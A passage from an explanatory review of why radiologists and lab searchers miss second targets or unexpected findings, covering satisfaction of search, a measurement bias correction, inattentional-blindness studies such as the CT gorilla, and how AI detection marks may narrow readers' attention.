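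Patient Care Online's *Mammograms meaning radiologists reign over computer* reports a similar result from a study led by Stephen Taplin. Radiologists were less likely to recommend further tests for a visible lesion when the program left it unmarked than when they read without the program. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that researchers have since also found a loss in reader performance with current AI.

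### Less searching or second thoughts

The readers in the British studies were told to examine the films normally before looking at the marks. If they had done this and kept everything they found, the software could not have reduced the number of cancers they recalled. Some may have looked at the marks sooner than instructed, or searched less carefully because they knew the marks were coming. Others may have noticed something suspicious but decided it was harmless because it had no mark.

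Alberdi and colleagues think that readers searching less and readers reconsidering what they had already seen both contributed. In the original trial, readers who had been unsure about a normal case without the software tended to make a better decision with it. Readers often change their minds on a second reading anyway, but there was no such systematic change for cancers. This suggests that readers took the absence of marks as reassurance about doubtful spots they had already seen, although the program's makers intended it only to help readers notice things.

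Observers also search less when marks are available. Health Imaging's *Missing the mark* describes two experiments by Trafton Drew and colleagues that used simulated images with some of the visual properties of mammograms. With the software, observers searched less of each image and were more likely to miss targets that it hadn't marked. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* likewise suggests that a mark gives one area priority and reduces the search elsewhere. But in that paper's first experiment, an incorrect mark also made participants more likely to mistake a cancer for a benign mass after they had found it. The group has not found this effect in all of its experiments.

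A hospital's options depend on which explanation is right. If radiologists search less because they expect help, delaying the marks may not be enough, since they know the marks are coming. If they dismiss spots they had already found suspicious, recording their unaided findings before showing the marks would at least reveal each change of mind. Neither precaution would help much when the software shows its marks from the start.

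Missing marks may lead radiologists to dismiss correct ones. Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiologists prove hasty dismissing breast CAD* describes a University of Chicago study in which eight radiologists reviewed 300 cases, including 69 cancers, before and after seeing the software's marks. They dismissed 70% of the correct marks. They were twice as likely to do so when a cancer was visible on two views but the software had marked it on only one. Those cancers were often very subtle, which may fully explain the difference, but the radiologists may also have taken the missing mark on one view as evidence against the correct mark on the other.

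## Laboratory searches for more than one target

Many of the experiments on films, scans and computer marks had 20 readers or fewer, because only people trained to read medical images can take part. Psychologists avoided this limit by using displays that anyone can search. They could then test more people, control exactly what each display contained, and find out whether the effect occurs only in radiology.

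*Generalized "satisfaction of search"* (Fleck, Samei and Mitroff, 2010) describes ten experiments in which untrained people searching non-medical displays showed satisfaction of search. The researchers also had airport security in mind, where a screener who spots a water bottle might then miss a box cutter in the same bag.

### Finding a T among Ls

In the usual task, people search a scatter of small rotated shapes, mostly Ls, and click on any Ts. Each screen has zero, one or two Ts. Some Ts are dark grey and easy to see, while others are as pale as most of the Ls. Researchers compare how often people find a pale T when it is the only T with how often they find one when a dark T is also on the screen. The dark T corresponds to the added abnormality in the radiology experiments, and the pale T to the test abnormality.

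Fleck and colleagues found that the effect depended on how often each kind of target appeared, pressure from time limits and rewards, and how many targets people expected. They concluded that the effect arises when searchers think a particular target is unlikely and are under pressure to be efficient. Both conditions are common in radiology.

The same experiments were a problem for the perceptual set explanation. According to the 2021 review by Adamo and colleagues, people missed second targets even when both Ts were pale. If finding the first T had primed them to look for pale Ts, they should have had little trouble finding the second.

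Similarity does make some difference when there are many kinds of target. The review describes a simulated baggage search with nearly 100 possible targets. People missed fewer second targets if the two items had the same colour or belonged to the same category, such as a gun and bullets. They missed the fewest when the items were identical, but still missed some.

These experiments usually count only the targets people find. Searchers don't rate their confidence, so researchers can't calculate the area under the ROC curve and may not notice if finding one target makes people more reluctant to report a second. This is probably a smaller problem with letters than with X-rays, since a T is easy to tell from an L once someone looks straight at it.

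### Gaze after the first find

In 2013 Matthew Cain, Stephen Adamo and Stephen Mitroff tracked people's eyes during this kind of search. Adamo's doctoral dissertation, *Grabbing Your Attention* (2016), reports that people had never looked at 55.2% of the second targets they missed. The figure was only about 10% for the lesions radiologists missed in the chest film experiment by Samuel's group.

The dissertation reports that people looked at about 20% of the missed second targets without detecting them, while the 2021 review puts this at around 50%. The review may have combined several categories that the original study kept separate.

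Adamo and colleagues suggest two reasons for the contrast with radiology. Radiologists know where lesions tend to occur, so they are more likely to look in the right place than people searching for Ts, which can be anywhere. Lesions can also blend into normal anatomy, so a radiologist can look at one without recognising it. If so, letter searches will overstate the role of where people look and understate the role of recognition.

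Cain's group also found that people rarely stopped searching immediately after finding the first target, which the researchers counted as evidence against early stopping. But this rules out only immediate stopping. A searcher who looks at five more letters and then quits with half the display unsearched has also stopped early.

The same laboratory later found evidence for early stopping by comparing individuals. Adamo's dissertation describes a 2015 study that measured how long each person kept searching after finding one target when they didn't find a second. People who stopped sooner missed more second targets, even after the researchers controlled for how well each person sustained attention in a separate task.

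### A lapse of less than half a second

When people watch a rapid stream of letters or pictures, they often miss a second target that appears 200 to 500 milliseconds after one they have detected. Psychologists call this the attentional blink. In *Self-Induced Attentional Blink* (2013), Adamo, Cain and Mitroff looked for the same lapse in people searching a still display, where their own eye movements determine when they see each target.

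Laboratory studies found a lapse, which Adamo's dissertation places 135 to 405 milliseconds after a person detects the first target or looks back at it. People make about four eye movements a second, so the lapse covers only the next one or two places they look. In the 1991 Iowa experiment, readers found the native lesion an average of 7 seconds after the nodule, so a single lapse could explain few of the misses there.

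But a new lapse can follow each time the eyes return to the first target. Cain's group found that people who looked back at the first target more often also missed more second targets. An AI outline that keeps attracting the eye could therefore cause repeated lapses. Lesions near the outline would be the most likely to be missed, because the reader would probably look there next.

Other results fit the resource depletion explanation, which holds that a found target uses up attention. In one experiment described in the 2021 review, clutter around a lone target did not affect detection, but clutter around a second target made people more likely to miss it. People with longer attentional blinks also missed more second targets.

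### Taking the found target away

If a found target causes misses by occupying attention or memory, removing it should reduce those misses. Cain and Mitroff tested this in 2013 by making the first target disappear once searchers detected it. Searchers then missed fewer second targets than when the first stayed on the screen. Cain and Mitroff suggested that searchers no longer had to hold the first target in working memory.

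The removal also took away something to look back at, which could explain the improvement without any change in memory.

In a related 2014 experiment, Cain and colleagues ended the search as soon as a person found one target, then showed the display again a few trials later with that target removed. People found the remaining target as often as they found single targets. This fits the memory explanation, but it would also happen if people had been stopping early, because the repeat started a new search in which they had not yet found anything.

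These results suggest an easily tested remedy for AI marks, which is to hide each outline once the radiologist has accepted or rejected it. The radiologist would still see the lesion, so the benefit might be smaller than with letters that vanish. Hiding the outline could also add to the load on memory if the radiologist then has to remember where it was.

### Expecting another target

People also search longer if they think there is more to find. The 2021 review describes an experiment in which Stothart and Brockmole sometimes asked people who had just found a target whether they expected another. Those who tended to expect one kept searching longer.

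Stopping soon after the first find is reasonable when second targets are rare, because a longer search will usually turn up nothing. Radiologists base their expectations on experience and the patient's history, so they may well search harder for a second fracture after a car crash than after a minor fall.

*Great expectations* describes an experiment in which slightly different instructions gave one group lower expectations than another. When a display had two targets, the groups found both about equally often (56% in the low-expectation group and 53% in the high-expectation group). The measured second-target effect still differed significantly between the groups, because researchers calculate it by comparing detection of second targets with detection of single targets. A change in how well people find single targets can therefore look like a change in the effect of finding a first target.

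### A bias in the measurement

The usual calculation has a more serious flaw. To study what happens after a first find, psychologists took the displays on which people found the easy target first and counted how often they then found the hard one. They compared this with how often people found the hard target when it was alone.

This leaves out the displays on which people found the hard target first. On those displays, it often happened to be easy to find, perhaps because it was near where the person started looking. The single-target figure still includes such easy cases, so the second-target figure will be lower even if finding one target has no effect on finding the other.

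Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020), in *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses*, showed how to calculate the size of this bias. Suppose people find target A on 60% of displays where it appears alone, and target B on 90%. Suppose also that finding one has no effect on finding the other, and that when people find both, they find A second 70% of the time. The table shows what would happen on 1,000 displays with both targets.

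| Outcome | Calculation | Displays |
|---|---|---|
| Both found, B first | 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.7 | 378 |
| Both found, A first | 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.3 | 162 |
| Only B found | 0.4 × 0.9 | 360 |
| Only A found | 0.6 × 0.1 | 60 |
| Neither found | 0.4 × 0.1 | 40 |

The usual calculation keeps only the 738 displays (378 + 360) on which people found B first. They found A on 378 of these, or 51%. A researcher who compared this with the 60% for single targets would report a 9-point loss that doesn't exist. Counting every find of A on all 1,000 displays gives 378 + 162 + 60 = 600, or 60%, the same as for single targets.

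Becker and colleagues' correction is to compare the observed rate with the 51% expected by chance instead of with the 60%. The general formula for the expected rate is:

P(A) × P(B) × s ÷ [P(A) × P(B) × s + P(B) × (1 − P(A))]

Here s is the share of searches finding both targets in which people found A second. P(B) cancels out, so how easy B is to find matters only if it changes the order in which people find the targets. If people always find B first, s is 1 and the bias disappears. In the example, an s of 50% would lower the expected rate to 43%.

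Researchers can take s from the two-target displays or estimate it from single-target displays. To estimate it, they pair each of a person's search times for a lone A with each of the same person's search times for a lone B, and count how often the time for B was shorter.

### How much of the effect survives

Becker and colleagues first applied the correction to two of their own experiments, in which a total of 59 students searched for Ts and Os among other letters. Both experiments had shown a significant effect by the usual calculation. After the correction, neither showed any sign of an effect, and the data were at least 4.5 times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one.

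They then reanalysed an experiment with dark and pale Ts that Adamo and colleagues had published in 2019. By the usual calculation, the effect had a Cohen's d of 1.63, meaning the average loss was 1.63 times the spread of losses between people. The correction roughly halved this, to 0.95 or 0.79 depending on how they estimated the order in which targets were found, but the effect was still clearly significant.

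Adamo's group had already noticed the bias and tried to remove it by matching displays. For each second target, they used the hit rate for the same target in the same position with the other T replaced by an L. Matching lowered d only to 1.50. Becker and colleagues found that it did little because position explains only a small part of how hard a target is to find on a given occasion. The same person may find a target quickly in one display and take much longer in an identical one, depending on where they start and how alert they are.

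However, some targets are hard to find every time. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* reports that 22 people saw each display twice. They missed a target both times in 17.8% of displays with one dark and one pale T, compared with 4.8% of displays with two dark Ts. The 4.8% is what chance alone would produce, so some pale Ts were consistently hard to find.

The correction matters less for radiology experiments that, like the 1990 Iowa one, did not use the order in which readers found abnormalities. Becker and colleagues are more suspicious of a later Iowa study in which the effect became significant only after the researchers excluded the 15% of cases where readers had not reported the added abnormality.

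Their own model suggests this suspicion is mistaken. In the table above, people found B on 900 displays and also found A on 540 (60%) of them. Leaving out the displays on which people missed B therefore creates no bias, provided the researcher keeps those on which they found A first. The effect in the Iowa study may have become clearer because the remaining cases were those in which a first find could lead readers to miss something else.

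### The first find as a template

By 2021 each of the three older explanations had some evidence behind it, and Adamo and colleagues proposed the attentional template theory to connect them through a single mechanism. An attentional template is the picture of a target that a searcher keeps in mind. According to the theory, the first target a person finds becomes the template for the rest of the search.

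The theory accounts for earlier findings through the effects of the new template, which draws attention to similar targets, as in the perceptual set explanation, and takes up working memory, as in the resource depletion explanation. Under the theory, the template then fades, so people who search for longer do part of their searching after its influence has worn off.

The last point gives a different reason why people who stop sooner miss more: they did most of their searching while the first find was still affecting them. The theory predicts that people will initially be better at finding targets similar to the first, and that dissimilar targets will catch up as the search goes on, which early stopping gives no reason to expect.

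If the theory applies to AI marks, it implies that an outlined nodule would help a radiologist find other nodules but make a fracture easier to miss, at least for a while. This assumes the radiologist uses the outlined nodule as a search template, which may depend on whether they accept the mark.

### Two lesions in a simulated breast

In *Assessing satisfaction of search in virtual mammograms for experienced and novice searchers*, Adamo, Roque and colleagues (2023) tested the theory with computer-generated breast images. They inserted masses and single calcifications at random positions. Each image with two lesions had two copies, each with one lesion removed. The experienced readers were 34 people recruited at a radiology conference, mostly residents, fellows and radiologists, and the novices were 42 students. All participants knew that an image could contain up to two lesions.

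Participants found 52.2% of single lesions but only 29.6% of second lesions. The 22.6-point gap was almost the same for experienced readers and novices.

Much of that gap is probably measurement bias. The researchers used matched images, a method that had removed little of the bias in the letter experiment. If two lesions are equally easy to find and a reader has an independent 52.2% chance of detecting each, the reader will find at least one on 77% of images and both on 27%. The second-lesion rate would then be 27 ÷ 77, or about 35%, even if finding the first lesion had no effect. That leaves a loss of about 6 points that the bias doesn't explain. The true loss could be somewhat larger, because matching removes part of the bias when lesions are harder to find in some positions in the breast than in others.

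The results for similarity differed between the groups.

| Second lesion | Novices found | Experienced readers found | Novices' time after first find | Experienced readers' time after first find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same type as the first | 36.7% | 29.4% | 5.8 s | 3.9 s |
| Other type | 18.9% | 29.8% | 10.8 s | 5.7 s |

Similarity between the lesions strongly affected how many second lesions the novices found, but did not affect how many the experienced readers found. Both groups found a second lesion faster when it was the same type as the first. The researchers took these faster times as support for the template theory and suggested that experience may change how people search or what they recognise. An experienced reader may be drawn to similar lesions first but still go on to check for others.

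There is a simpler explanation for the novices' hit rates. Suppose a novice finds 70% of calcifications and 30% of masses, and finding one lesion has no effect on finding another. The novice will often find both lesions in a pair of calcifications and neither in a pair of masses. The second-lesion rate is 41% across these two kinds of pair, but only 27% for a calcification paired with a mass. Novices could therefore seem to do better with similar lesions just because they spot one type more easily. This could also explain the quicker times, since most of the similar pairs in which they found both lesions would be pairs of the easier type.

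The task was also a poor test of expertise. Experienced readers were faster than the students, but they found no more lesions overall and clicked on normal tissue about as often, doing so at least once on more than half the images. The lesions were in random places, and nobody could zoom in or adjust the contrast. The two lesions in a similar pair were also identical in size and shape, which real lesions seldom are. Experienced readers showed no similarity effect in this task, but they may show one on images where their training helps them.

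### Faces hidden in a forest

Experiments with letters and simulated lesions had found only modest evidence of early stopping. Hollingworth and colleagues suspected that letter searches were too unlike radiology to reveal it. A searcher can check letters one by one and know when none are left, but a radiologist looks for vague shapes in a dense image, can't be sure of having seen everything, and has other cases waiting.

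In a 2026 study, researchers hid faint, semi-transparent faces in photographs of forests and jungles. A computer program compared each face with every part of the scene, then placed easy-to-find faces where they stood out more and hard-to-find faces where they blended in. The faces were happy or angry, to mimic a search for more than one type of abnormality.

Each of 36 scenes came in three versions, with an easy face, a hard face or both. Each participant saw only one version of each scene, and the researchers rotated the versions between groups. Another 12 scenes had only an easy face, and 12 had no face. The participants clicked on each face they found, judged its expression and rated their confidence, then went back to the scene. They decided when to move on, but had to finish all 60 scenes within 30 minutes.

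The 60 lay participants were 18 to 30 years old and took part online. The researchers also tested 18 radiologists at the 2023 European Congress of Radiology, using 30 of the scenes and a 15-minute limit.

| Measure | Lay participants | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Hard faces found when alone | 58.3% | 68.5% |
| Hard faces found when an easy face was also present | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| Hard faces found after the easy face | 46.2% | 47.4% |
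| Rate expected after Becker's correction if the easy face had no effect | 55.4% | 66.3% |
| Time before giving up, hard face missed and nothing else to find | 16.5 s | 31.9 s |
| Time before giving up, easy face found but hard face missed | 12.8 s | 21.2 s |

Participants found about 95% of the easy faces whether or not the scene also had a hard one, but they missed more of the hard faces when there was an easy one. The correction makes little difference here, because people almost always found the easy face first. For lay participants, the correction removes about 3 points of a 12-point gap, and the remaining 9 points are significant (p = .003). The effect in radiologists also remains significant after it (p = .013).

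Both groups also gave up sooner after finding an easy face. For lay participants, the times in the table exclude time spent clicking and answering questions. Because of a programming error, the researchers couldn't subtract this reporting time for the radiologists. They estimate that it made up nearly 4 of the radiologists' 21.2 seconds, which would make the real difference larger than the one in the table.

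If stopping early causes the misses, the people who stop soonest should show the largest effect. To test this in the lay participants, the researchers measured how long each person kept searching after finding the easy face in scenes with no other face. This kept the measure independent of the two-face scenes, whose results they wanted to explain. Individual averages ranged from 2.4 to 21.2 seconds. People who searched longer found more of the hard faces in two-face scenes (r = 0.54), and the easy face reduced their detection of hard faces less (r = −0.32, p = .014).

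With a correlation of −0.32, search time accounts for about a tenth of the variation between people in the size of the effect. The true link may be stronger, because each person's effect is a noisy measure, calculated as the difference between two rates based on 12 scenes each. But the correlation can't show that searching longer would have prevented the misses, because careful people may search longer and also be better at finding a second face for other reasons. A more direct test would require some participants to keep searching for a set time after the first find.

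The radiologists' results are less certain. Each radiologist saw only six hard faces alone and six with an easy face, so the 18.5-point drop amounts to about one face per person. The researchers also had fewer than half the 40 participants they had calculated they needed. Because of the missing times, they could not test whether the radiologists who stopped soonest showed the largest effect. Still, the radiologists showed no sign of being protected from the effect, even though they are trained to keep looking after a find.

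### Why people stopped sooner

The time limit may have encouraged the radiologists to stop, since they spent an average of 26.9 of the 30 seconds available on each scene. It is less likely to explain why the lay participants stopped, as they averaged 18.6 seconds.

The mix of scenes also gave people a good reason to stop after finding an easy face. Each lay participant saw 36 scenes with an easy face, and only 12 of those also had a hard one. Of the 24 scenes without an easy face, 12 had a hard face. The chance that a scene held a hard face was therefore one in three after a participant had found an easy one, compared with about one in two if they had found nothing early on. The participants weren't told these proportions and received no feedback in the main session, but they may have gained a rough sense of them. Hollingworth and colleagues list the small share of two-face scenes as a possible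 reason for the early stopping.

In breast screening, by contrast, nearly all women have no cancer, so a reader who has found nothing has little reason to keep searching. A woman with one suspicious mass is presumably more likely than most to have another. If readers use these odds to decide when to stop, finding one mass should make them search a mammogram for longer. The forest result applies more naturally to examinations where radiologists expect to find something and usually find only one thing.

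### What this means for the radiology results

The forest experiment changes how strong the equal reading times from 1991 are as evidence. Hollingworth and colleagues object that those totals include time spent on the first lesion, so they can hide a shorter search for anything else.

Lay participants spent 16.88 seconds, including the time for reporting, on scenes where they found the easy face and missed the hard one, and 16.90 seconds on scenes where they missed a lone hard face. From these total times alone, the researchers would have found no early stopping. The CT experiment, which measured time on separate parts of the chest, had already shown that readers can spend less time searching without finishing sooner.

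A narrower search may have caused some of the apparent reluctance to report in the 2015 experiment with digital chest images. The forest task gives this idea a little support, because lay participants' false clicks also fell, from 4.6% of scenes with one face to 3.2% of scenes with two. That difference may be due to chance.

The gaze recordings from chest films are harder to dismiss, because stopping early can't explain why a reader missed an abnormality after looking at it for several seconds. Hollingworth and colleagues didn't track eye movements, so we don't know whether their participants looked at the hard faces they missed.

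A face in a forest is also usually easier to identify than a shadow on a lung. Most of the difficulty is in noticing the face, whereas a radiologist who notices a shadow may still have to decide whether it is a tumour, a vessel or an old scar. The forest task therefore probably overstates the share of misses that come from searching too little, just as letter displays do.

Early stopping therefore seems to be a cause of second-target misses, and the older reading times are now only weak evidence against it. It seems most likely to matter for faint lesions that need a second look and for examinations too large to take in at once. For missed abnormalities that readers looked at for a long time on chest films, failures of recognition and decisions not to report remain better explanations. Hollingworth and colleagues say that settling the question for radiology will require studies of radiologists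 reading medical images.

A similar experiment could test AI marks. Lay participants found the easy faces after about 3 seconds and then searched for less time than when they had found nothing. An AI outline could lead a radiologist to a lesion just as early, even if the lesion is faint. To test whether the radiologist then spends less time searching, researchers would have to subtract the time spent checking the outline. Otherwise, the total reading time could again hide the difference.

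## Expert readers who miss what they are not looking for

Radiologists can miss a lesion because they are looking for something else, even if they have not already found another abnormality. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, the failure to notice a visible but unexpected object while attending to another task. Software that marks only lung nodules might contribute to it by leading a radiologist to treat every film as a search for nodules, including films on which it marks nothing.

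### Unexpected objects in plain view

*Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) credits the term to Arien Mack and Irvin Rock, who asked people which arm of a briefly flashed cross was longer. After several rounds, another object appeared with the cross. Typically, 25% to 75% of people miss the extra object in such experiments. In the best-known example, a 1999 experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, people watched a video and counted ball passes between players in white shirts while ignoring those between players in black shirts. About half didn't notice someone in a gorilla suit walk through the game.

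The task also influences which objects people notice. In a later experiment, people who tracked black shapes and ignored white ones were more likely to notice an unexpected dark grey shape than a light grey one. The pattern reversed when they tracked the white shapes. Hults and colleagues suggest that a radiologist searching for something light on a film might notice unexpected light spots more easily than dark ones. This bias resembles perceptual set, but it comes from the task rather than from a first find.

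The review, which Simons co-wrote, sets strict conditions for calling a miss inattentional blindness. The object must be entirely unexpected, people must be able to do their task without noticing it, and researchers must directly measure whether people noticed it. This usually allows only one test per person, because someone who has heard about a gorilla will look out for another. They are then dividing attention between two tasks, which may involve different mental processes.

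People who do worse on vigilance tests tend to miss more second targets, but a meta-analysis of 38 articles found that standard cognitive tests hardly predict who will miss an unexpected object. If so, hospitals can't prevent misses of unexpected objects by hiring more attentive radiologists. They would have to change the task or have someone with a different task look at the image too.

### A missing collarbone and a gorilla in the lung

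In 2006 E. James Potchen described a test in which radiologists read a set of chest films, one of them from a patient with no left collarbone. Roughly 60% missed this when they thought the films came from routine check-ups. When Potchen said the films came from a search for cancer, about 17% missed it. Cancer can spread to bone, so the hint gave radiologists a reason to check the skeleton, even though it didn't mention the collarbone. It also implied that the films were more likely to be abnormal, so the radiologists may have searched everything more carefully.

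In *The invisible gorilla strikes again*, Drew, Vo and Wolfe (2013) had 24 radiologists scroll through five chest CT scans in search of lung nodules. The last scan contained an inserted picture of a gorilla that extended over five slices and was 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists (83%) didn't report the gorilla, even though more than half of those 20 had looked straight at it. Another 25 people with no medical training did the same search, and all of them missed it.

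The gorilla's size evidently didn't make it much easier to notice. Wolfe points out that the radiologists were looking for small, round, white nodules, while the gorilla was large, irregular and black. He treats it as an odd kind of incidental finding and suggests that the nodules' features steered attention away from it. Poor coverage of the scan can't explain most of the misses, because so many radiologists looked directly at the gorilla.

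It is uncertain whether expertise helped. Four of 24 radiologists noticed the gorilla, compared with none of the 25 lay people (p = 0.05, Fisher's exact test). Hults and colleagues consider the evidence unclear. They also note that the researchers asked three increasingly specific questions about the gorilla without stating which answers counted as noticing it.

In later studies, similarly few people noticed a gorilla. In one, 51 chiropractic students viewed 20 radiographs, three of which contained a gorilla, and between 10% and 20% noticed each gorilla. Anyone who spotted the first could have looked for the others, so only the first was a proper test. In an online survey of 699 anaesthesiologists and residents, 34 (4.9%) reported a gorilla's head in the shadow of the heart on a chest film. But the survey had asked them to highlight remarkable findings, and neither study tested radiologists.

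A more basic objection is that a gorilla is not a disease, and radiologists learn to disregard shapes that don't matter to the patient. Years of training might still protect them from missing a visible tumour, because they know what one looks like and have strong reasons to report it. Hults and colleagues see a trade-off. Because nobody expects a gorilla, it is a better test of inattentional blindness but weaker evidence about the errors radiologists make at work.

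### A breast cancer on a scan for lung nodules

To meet this objection, *The invisible breast cancer* (Williams, Carrigan and colleagues, 2021) replaced the gorilla with real abnormalities. Fifty radiologists, half of them residents, read a practice scan and six more chest CT scans, and clicked on every nodule of at least 3 mm. The last scan also showed swollen lymph nodes and a breast mass 9.1 cm across. The mass was visible on 17 of the 66 slices and about 30 times the size of the smallest nodules. The researchers then asked the radiologists whether this scan had shown signs of breast cancer or swollen nodes.

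A separate group of 30 radiologists viewed the same scan and a normal one online. They had a checklist of abnormalities, including nodules, a breast mass and swollen lymph nodes, and ticked any they saw.

| Abnormality | Missed while marking nodules (50 radiologists) | Missed with the list (30 radiologists) |
|---|---|---|
| Breast mass | 33 (66%) | 1 (3%) |
| Swollen lymph nodes | 15 (30%) | 3 (10%) |

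None of the 30 reported a mass or swollen nodes on the normal scan, so the list didn't simply encourage guessing. The study may slightly undercount the first group's misses. Three of the 17 radiologists who said they had seen signs of breast cancer had answered no to at least one earlier, more general question about whether the scan looked different or showed other findings. They may have said yes only because the later question suggested it.

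The comparison shows that the mass was easy to see for anyone looking for it. It probably exaggerates the effect of the narrow task, because the list named the mass. In ordinary work, a radiologist reading a chest CT gets no instruction to check for a breast mass or to mark only nodules. A third group, asked to report anything abnormal without a list, would probably have missed the mass more often than the list group but less often than the nodule group.

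Satisfaction of search may also have contributed. The last scan contained 11 nodules, and radiologists found 58% of nodules on average, so a typical reader would have marked about six by the end. Williams and colleagues distinguish their result from subsequent search misses, which they describe as failures to find a known target, usually of the same type as the first. That description fits many laboratory searches but not the Iowa experiments, in which a nodule made readers miss other kinds of abnormality. Showing the same mass on a scan with no nodules would separate the effect of the task from the effect of finding nodules. The list group saw the nodules too, and 29 of the 30 reported them, so the nodules alone don't stop someone from finding the mass if they have a reason to look for it.

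Shorter searches may explain some of the misses, although Williams and colleagues argue that stopping early wasn't the cause because radiologists who missed the abnormalities searched for about as long as those who noticed them. Radiologists who missed the mass spent an average of 122 seconds on the scan, compared with 145 seconds for those who noticed it. The difference could be due to chance, but the researchers rated the evidence as inconclusive in their own analysis. For the swollen nodes, the averages were 106 seconds for those who missed them and 140 seconds for those who noticed them (p = .049). The researchers write that those who noticed the nodes spent less time, but the averages they report show the opposite.

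The abnormality's location seems to have mattered more than its size. The mass was outside the chest wall, while the swollen nodes were inside it, closer to where radiologists were looking for nodules. Radiologists who missed the mass looked at it for an average of half a second, compared with 2.3 seconds for those who noticed it, though some may have looked longer because they had noticed it. Wolfe describes some radiologists as "drillers", who keep their eyes on one part of the slice while they scroll through the whole stack, then move to the next part. A driller who covers only the lungs may never look directly at the breast.

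Experience made no clear difference. Radiologists who noticed the mass had an average of 12.8 years of experience and those who missed it had 12.1, and chest specialists did no better than others. The researchers conclude that expertise gives no protection, which may be too strong. The study used one scan, only 17 radiologists noticed the mass, and the margin of error allows a difference in average experience of 7 or 8 years in either direction.

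Evidence from other professions is mixed on whether experts miss less than novices. Hults and colleagues describe a simulated traffic stop in which a third of experienced police officers missed a gun on the dashboard, compared with 58% of trainees. But when anaesthesiologists and medical students watched a video of an operation, 42% of the anaesthesiologists noticed the patient's head move, compared with 83% of the students. Experts may be more likely than novices to notice what they were trained to look for, but less likely to notice other things.

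### When radiologists have to report everything

Most radiologists have to report incidental findings (abnormalities unrelated to the reason for the examination), not just mark nodules. Williams and colleagues cite an analysis in which about a quarter of diagnostic images had incidental findings. Radiologists therefore know that something else may be there, even if they don't know what.

Another study by Williams's group suggests that this general duty may offset the effect of a named task. Radiologists and residents read abdominal CT scans and reported anything that concerned them. The researchers told 18 of them that the patients were liver donors and 19 that the patients were kidney donors. Two scans showed liver abnormalities and two showed kidney abnormalities. The readers searched the named organ more thoroughly but detected no fewer abnormalities in the other organ.

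This study is a better model of everyday reading than the nodule task, and it weighs against a large effect of naming an organ. But it could easily have missed a small effect, because each reader had only two abnormalities per organ and detected an average of 1.76 of the four. Hults and colleagues add that the researchers didn't report results separately for the first abnormality each reader encountered. Finding an abnormality outside the named organ early could have made readers check more widely on later scans.

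Naming a lesion may help more than naming an organ. Hults and colleagues describe a study of brain scans in which neuroradiologists reading routinely missed the lesions in 21 of 60 patients. Two radiologists told to look for that type of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 of the 60. But all the patients had lesions, so the instruction may only have lowered the two radiologists' decision threshold.

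Clinical records are harder to interpret. Hults and colleagues cite a review in which only about a quarter of CT reports for patients with an extra rib mentioned it. Some radiologists may not have noticed the rib, while others may have seen it and thought it too harmless to mention.

### Particular objects and broad categories

In 2017 Wolfe's laboratory devised a task for studying incidental findings with lay people. Participants memorise photographs of three specific objects, such as a particular mug, and the names of three broad categories, such as animals or furniture, then search displays for any of them. The specific objects represent the suspected diagnosis, and the categories represent whatever else a radiologist should report. The researchers call this mixed hybrid search, "mixed" because there are two kinds of target and "hybrid" because people must search both the display and their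 memory.

Participants missed the broad targets far more often than the particular objects. When the broad targets appeared on only 10% of trials, participants missed 36.6% of them, compared with 3.6% of the particular objects. When both types were equally common, they missed 23% and 9%, so rarity explains only part of the difference. Participants knew which categories to look for, so their misses weren't inattentional blindness in the strict sense.

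A follow-up study in 2020 tested three remedies, each with about a dozen participants.

| Procedure | Broad targets missed |
|---|---|
| Reminders: every tenth display had a red box around one object, often from a target category | 30% |
| Separate questions about particular objects and about categories | 35% |
| Checklist: a yes or no answer for each of the six targets on every display | 18% |

The reminders made no difference, which suggests that people hadn't forgotten the categories. They could also recognise the objects, since they correctly identified 98% of the category members that had a red box around them. They had difficulty noticing these objects among the others. Asking separate questions didn't help either, because people spent only about a second on the second question and rarely searched the display again properly.

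Only the checklist reduced misses, and it increased the average time per display from roughly 3 seconds with the separate questions to about 8.5 seconds. Targets were also more common in the checklist experiment, with at least one on 70% of displays instead of 50%. This may have made people search harder, so the checklist might not explain the whole reduction.

Checklists for chest films had failed to remove satisfaction of search, possibly because reading films differs from the laboratory task. The laboratory checklist named every possible target, and the targets were easy to identify. A radiologist's checklist can name only regions or broad groups of disease, because a list of every possible incidental finding would be too long to use.

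The same experiment also separates incidental misses from satisfaction of search. Participants missed 18.5% of broad targets that appeared alone and 18.1% of those that appeared with one of the particular objects, so finding the particular object evidently didn't affect whether they noticed the animal or piece of furniture. They missed these because they were searching for several things at once, or because broad categories are harder to search for. No group searched for the categories alone, so the follow-up can't distinguish between these reasons or prove that having a specific target in mind causes the other misses.

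### From a named task to a marked lesion

With software that marks only nodules, a radiologist must repeatedly decide whether something is a nodule, which may make nodules seem to be the point of the examination. If so, the software could narrow what radiologists notice the way a named task does, even though it doesn't instruct them to ignore the ribs. This is an inference, because none of the studies of radiologists in this section used AI marks.

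The nearest test of guidance on the image comes from surgery. Hults and colleagues describe an experiment in which surgeons and trainees steered a camera through a model cadaver containing a stray screw and a displaced optic nerve. Those who saw outlines of arteries and nerves drawn over the camera's view steered more accurately, but only 1 of 15 noticed the screw or the nerve, compared with 12 of 17 who had the plain view. In a similar study of medical students and junior doctors, 9 of 10 noticed a surgical clip without guidance, compared with 2 to 4 of every 10 with an overlay, depending on the type, and 4 of 10 with guidance on a separate screen.

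Because a separate screen was involved, the outlines alone may not explain the result. In another experiment, overlays on a video of an operation made no substantial difference to what surgeons noticed, but counting instrument movements reduced the share who noticed a swab at the edge of the picture from 47% to 8%. The researchers suggest that overlays did harm in earlier studies because surgeons had to manage the equipment that produced them. If so, checking AI marks could narrow a radiologist's attention more than seeing them does, and a program with many false marks would be worse than one with few.

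Nodule software probably has a much smaller effect than the 66% miss rate for the breast mass might suggest. A radiologist using it still has to report on the whole film. The readers of the donor scans had to do the same, and they showed no measurable loss. Rib fractures are also closer to the lungs than the breast mass was.

An experiment could test the inference by giving radiologists chest films with rib fractures and telling them that the software looks only for nodules. They would report every abnormality, with the software on in some sessions and off in others. The most informative films would have a fracture but no nodule and no marks, so neither a first-find effect nor an all-clear effect should occur. If radiologists still missed more fractures with the software on, the likely reason would be that it had narrowed their task.

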